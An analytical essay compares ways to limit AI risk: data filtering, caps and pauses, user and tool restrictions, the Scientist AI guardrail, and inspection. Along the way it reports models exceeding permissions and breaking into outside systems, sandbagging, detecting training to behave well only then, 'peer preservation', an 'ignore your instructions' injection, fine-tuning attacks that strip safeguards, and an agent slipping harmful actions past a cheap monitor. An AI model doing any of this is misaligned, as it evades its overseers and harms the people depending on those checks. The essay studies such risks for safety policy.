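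A keyword filter flagged every document with at least two suspect terms, about 8% of the main training set. The strictest version removed all the flagged documents. A milder version sent flagged documents from the final phase of training to a classifier and restored the ones classified as harmless. The classifier used less than 1% as much computing as the training.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models' knowledge with questions on biology that is harmless in itself but related to weapons. Guessing on the standard four-choice test should score 25%, but always picking the longest answer scores 46%, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. In a harder version, which scored each answer without showing the model the alternatives, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers observed no loss of ability on unrelated subjects.

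The researchers then tried to teach the models the missing subject, using 305 million tokens of biology text over 10,000 training steps. The filtered models were substantially resistant, whereas people can usually undo safeguards added after training within a few hundred steps. The attack took about 17 hours on two chips, which would cost around $100 at an illustrative $3 per chip per hour. Bengio (2023), in *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, told a US Senate forum that removing the safeguards from Meta's Llama 2 had cost only a few hundred dollars. Filtering therefore seems to withstand the kind of cheap attack that defeats ordinary safeguards. But a government laboratory could spend thousands of times more, and a larger model might infer some of the missing material from the biology left in its training data.

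Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues gave filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models did well. An agent that can search the web could therefore recover some of its missing knowledge. The researchers reply that a person who can find the passage could read it themselves. That is a good reply for a single fact, but an agent might also combine hundreds of papers that a beginner couldn't follow.

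They also see an advantage in this weakness. A company that keeps its model's parameters private could store sensitive knowledge in a separate database and give only trusted users, such as vaccine laboratories, access to it. This would replace part of a capability limit with an affordance restriction, which the company could lift for one customer at a time.

Filtering works best for subjects that most users never need. Hacking would be much harder to filter out, because a model that writes good software has already learned much of what a hacker needs to know. Filtering also has no direct effect on goals. A filtered agent with a reason to resist shutdown would still have that reason, though it would have fewer dangerous skills.

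### Caps and pauses

A cap on general capability would reduce every kind of harm, including gradual disempowerment, since AI systems that can't do most people's jobs can't make those people unnecessary. Of the three approaches, it would also give up the most benefits.

In his 2023 statement, Bengio proposed that developers of potentially catastrophic systems should have to demonstrate safety before they finish training them, as drug companies do before they sell a medicine. Regulators can't measure the abilities of a system that doesn't exist yet, so he suggested using the computing power for training as a stand-in, since it is much easier to measure. But regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold as training methods improved. If the computing power needed for a given ability halved every year, then after three years a fixed cap would allow systems as capable as those that originally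 needed eight times the cap.

Companies have so far relied on voluntary commitments to pause. Anthropic's original scaling policy, from 2023, promised to pause training if the company's safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. Under the version that took effect in February 2026, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. If every company adopted this condition, only the leader could be required to pause, and in a close race no company would be.

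Anthropic and OpenAI paused some work later that year, after their models had broken into other organisations' systems. Anthropic halted outside hacking evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. OpenAI stopped some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its permissions in internal tests. By 1 December, AISI had reported test results for GPT-6.2 Astra.

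These pauses are evidence that companies will accept some delay after a serious incident, but only weak evidence that they would accept a lasting limit, because the pauses were short and each company decided for itself when to resume. Outsiders would also struggle to verify a pause, since they can't see which training runs a company has stopped.

In CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, Bengio now urges companies, governments and laboratory employees to stop developing ever more capable AI systems. In 2025, he said he focused on goals because he thought such a halt very unlikely. The two positions are consistent, since removing goals would matter most if nobody stops.

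### Restricting users and tools

Developers can restrict who uses a system or restrict the system's own means of acting. OpenAI took the first approach with GPT-6 Astra, which it classed in September 2026 as its first model to reach the "Critical" level for hacking. It limited the full hacking features to a small group, and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

Such limits mainly reduce misuse without removing the skill from the model. AISI's December tests, run with the safeguards switched off, showed how much hacking ability remained. The limits therefore work only until someone gets around the refusals, steals the parameters or publishes an equally capable model. Downloadable models follow closed ones so closely that an equally capable one will probably be published within months.

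In September OpenAI also restricted its models' own means of acting by suspending tool use by its most capable models. The suspension of training lasted only days before it turned to offline training, sandboxes and monitoring, which let much more work continue but give less certain protection.

A total restriction is easy to check. An inspector can confirm that a computer has no network connection, but an agent running on it can't book a flight or fix a customer's software.

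Bengio's 2023 statement proposes another restriction, a one-way off-switch held by a regulator. He argues that a developer might not want to turn off a dangerous system that was earning a lot of money. The switch would remove the system's ability to keep running, whatever the developer wanted. It would work only on computers the regulator could reach, so it would not stop copies that people had downloaded and run elsewhere.

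### Replacing agents or checking them

Developers could use Scientist AI instead of agents or use it to supervise them. Replacing agents would remove the main source of loss-of-control risk. TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy* reports Bengio's view that people can have the benefits of AI without agents. This is plausible for much of science, where a laboratory can use a good prediction and do the experiments itself, but less so for the virtual employees that AI companies are trying to build, because customers want them to do the work as well as give advice.

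If Scientist AI only checked agents, companies could keep using them, but safety would depend on the checking. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* acknowledges that small risks add up over many approved actions. If each of 1,000 answers raised the odds of a catastrophe by 1%, together they would multiply the odds by about 21,000. The paper suggests a fixed risk budget for the whole series. To keep the total increase to 10%, each answer could raise the odds by only about 0.01% on average. A network would have to estimate risk very precisely to enforce this limit without blocking a lot of harmless work.

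Training a guardrail as capable as the agent would also be expensive. According to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, LawZero started with $30 million and just over a dozen researchers. Bengio says it planned to demonstrate the method on open-source models, then try to persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at the scale of the leading models.

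LawZero does not seem to have reached that stage. In January 2026, Bengio told Fortune (2026) that he was "very confident" that people can build AI without hidden goals, but his confidence rests mostly on theory. By late November, LawZero's research page still described Scientist AI as something it was building towards. The page listed no trained Scientist AI, and its only experimental paper studied existing language models. In its July announcement, LawZero said that its mathematical argument rests on assumptions, and it proposed experiments to test them.

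If the design works, it should handle malicious web pages better than current agents do. The system would store a page's text as something that somebody wrote, so it would not treat "ignore your instructions" as a command. According to *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, this should give partial protection against prompt injection, but not against an attacker who corrupts the step that labels the text. Someone could also choose the training data or the starting assumptions so that even an honest calculation favoured a harmful result. No goal would appear in the system, because the bias would be built into what counts as the correct answer.

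### What an inspector could verify

An inspector can test for a capability by asking the system to use it. Success proves that the system has the capability, but a system can have it and still fail, because the test is poor or the system is deliberately underperforming. A stricter test is to train the system further on the dangerous subject, as *Deep Ignorance* does. If it still fails after thousands of training steps, it is unlikely to have been hiding the knowledge.

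Affordances are easier to list. An inspector can check the connections, permissions and users one by one, then attack the sandbox to test it. This won't find every flaw, but engineers can repair the ones it finds.

No test can yet certify that a system has no goals, and LawZero's researchers accept that this includes their own design. The design's Explainer would help only with reasons that the system can put into words, and those reasons might never reflect a hidden process elsewhere in the network.

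A further problem is that a system with hidden goals might recognise when it is being trained and behave well until training ends. In LawZero's one experimental paper, researchers disturbed the internal activity of models with 8 to 32 billion parameters as the models read a passage. They either switched off parts of that activity (known as dropout) or added random noise. The models could tell which sentence had been disturbed, often with perfect accuracy, and could learn from examples in the prompt to distinguish dropout from noise. Some developers use dropout during training, so a model might use it as a sign that it is being trained.

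Inspectors can check how developers trained a system more easily than they can check what it learned. They could confirm, for example, that nobody had used the effects of released predictions as a training signal, or that a filter had removed certain documents. Such checks would rule out some of the ways the system could have acquired goals, but they wouldn't prove that it had none. They are the most useful checks on goal removal at present, but they require access that companies rarely give outsiders.

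### When two restrictions are no better than one

Bengio and colleagues restrict both goals and affordances so that if one restriction fails, the other can still prevent harm. The second restriction adds less protection if the two often fail for the same reason.

Engineers who assess nuclear power stations estimate this with a simple model, in which β is the share of failures that have a common cause. If each of two safeguards fails with probability f, then

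P(both fail) ≈ β × f + ((1 − β) × f)².

With f at 1%, the results are:

| Share of failures with a common cause | Chance that both fail | Improvement over one safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.01% | 100 times |
| 10% | 0.11% | 9 times |
| 50% | 0.50% | 2 times |
| 100% | 1.00% | None |

If even 10% of one safeguard's failures have a cause that also disables the second, the second loses most of its benefit. In 2011 the tsunami at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant disabled nearly all the emergency diesel generators at once, although they were meant to back each other up.

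For Scientist AI, a common cause could be the slack that approximation errors leave in its answers. Using a second copy of the system as the guardrail would add little protection, because it would make the same errors.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues studied a similar problem by combining filtering with circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal processing of harmful text. They attacked the models by training them on biology papers, by supplying a passage with the answer, and by doing both.

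| Defence | Training on biology papers | Passage with the answer | Both attacks together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Resisted | Failed | Failed |
| Circuit breaking | Failed | Resisted | Failed |
| Filtering and circuit breaking | Resisted | Resisted | Failed |

Filtering and circuit breaking each cover the other's weakness, so together they look strong against either attack alone. But anyone who has the parameters can combine the attacks, using further training to undo the circuit breaking and then giving the model a passage with the information that filtering left out. Keeping the parameters secret would prevent the combined attack, whatever the model had learned.

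The best second safeguard for a goal-free predictor is therefore probably something simpler, such as a spending limit in ordinary code, having no network connection, or a person who must approve irreversible actions. These can fail too, but a neural network's mistake is unlikely to be the cause. Another AI system may be a worse safeguard. *AI Safety* describes "peer preservation", in which AI systems break safety rules to protect other AI systems, and suggests that they may have learned this by imitating human drives. If an agent and its supervisor both learned from human text, the supervisor might be lenient for the same reason that the agent misbehaves.

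### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Anthony Aguirre and Max Tegmark, physicists who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, propose a rule that leaves developers more choice. It would allow systems that are strong in any two of autonomy, generality and intelligence, but not in all three. Aguirre sets out the policy in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, where he uses "AGI" to mean autonomous general intelligence. He calls for limits on the computing power used to train and run AI, and for strict legal liability for systems that combine all three properties.

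Intelligence, generality and autonomy can be combined in pairs to make different kinds of product. Self-driving cars are intelligent and autonomous but not general. A system that answers difficult questions on any subject can be general and intelligent without acting by itself. A household assistant could be general and autonomous without being very intelligent. A company could therefore leave out whichever property its customers would miss least.

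The proposal and Scientist AI share a backer, the Future of Life Institute, which TRT World lists among LawZero's supporters, but they differ over agents. Under Aguirre and Tegmark's rule, nobody could deploy a highly capable general agent, even with a good guardrail. Bengio and colleagues would prefer that nobody built one, but they designed their guardrail partly in case companies do so anyway.

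The rule needs a threshold for each property, and the need is urgent because coding agents already work for long periods without supervision on many kinds of task, and the best models can carry out attacks that once took experts days. A strict threshold would ban products that people use every day, while a lenient one might allow the systems the rule is supposed to prevent. Autonomy would be particularly hard to regulate, because users can make a general and intelligent model autonomous by running it in a scaffold.

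### Keeping to a strategy when competitors don't

Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that human-level AI would be worth about $10 quadrillion today, many times more than anyone has invested in it. With that much money at stake, a company that limits its product expects to lose customers to one that doesn't. Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026) reports Bengio's view that most leading laboratories keep building agents because they are under pressure to make money and cut costs quickly. Anthropic has since gone public, so it must also satisfy public shareholders.

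A measure is more likely to survive this pressure if it costs little. Filtering one subject is cheap and leaves the rest of the model intact. Restricting a few dangerous features disappoints only a small share of customers. A company that adopted a broad cap or a ban on agents would lose much of its business, so either measure would probably need a law that also applied to the company's competitors.

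A guardrail, in which a predictor checks an agent's actions, falls between these approaches. LawZero argues that in its design a more accurate predictor is also a safer one. Even if this is right, running a predictor as capable as the agent on every action could roughly double the computing cost. A company could save money by checking in two stages, as O'Brien and colleagues did when they used a keyword list to decide which documents their classifier should read. If a cheap check cleared 90% of actions and the full predictor examined the rest, the extra cost might be little more than 10%. But to avoid the full predictor, an agent would then only have to make a harmful action look routine to the cheap check.

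Companies might still accept a guardrail if it let them sell agents to hospitals or banks that would otherwise refuse to buy them. Bengio and colleagues also hope that a safe way to get many of AI's benefits would make countries more willing to agree on limits, because they would be giving up less. This seems reasonable, but there would have to be a working system that people could compare with the agents already on sale.

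The table compares the strategies when developers use each one alone.

| | Capability limit | Affordance restriction | Goal removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms it would prevent | Misuse and loss of control that need the missing skills; a broad cap also limits gradual disempowerment | Misuse and loss of control, while the restriction holds | Planned escape by the system itself, but not misuse, coups or honest mistakes |
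| Verification | Tests can find a skill but can't prove that it is absent; inspectors can check training data and computing power | Inspectors can list and attack the known connections but may miss unknown flaws | Tests can find some goals but can't certify that there are none; inspectors can check the training process |
| What undoes it | Further training, documents supplied by users, connections to other systems, more efficient training methods | Software flaws, misconfiguration, persuasion, stolen parameters, users who grant more access | A scaffold that supplies a goal, biased data, retraining on the effects of predictions |
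| Usefulness lost | Little if developers filter one subject; a lot with narrow systems or broad caps | Little if developers restrict a few features; most of an agent's value if they remove its tools | Little for forecasting and much of science; a lot for work that requires acting, unless the system only checks agents |
| Survival under competition | Likely for filtering; unlikely for long pauses or caps without binding rules | Likely for narrow limits; OpenAI's broad suspension of training lasted days | Possible as a guardrail if it is cheap to run; unlikely as a replacement for agents without binding rules |
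| Evidence by December 2026 | Filtering resisted cheap attacks on small models; company pauses lasted weeks | Companies use it widely, and it has failed several times | A theoretical argument and no trained Scientist AI on LawZero's research page |
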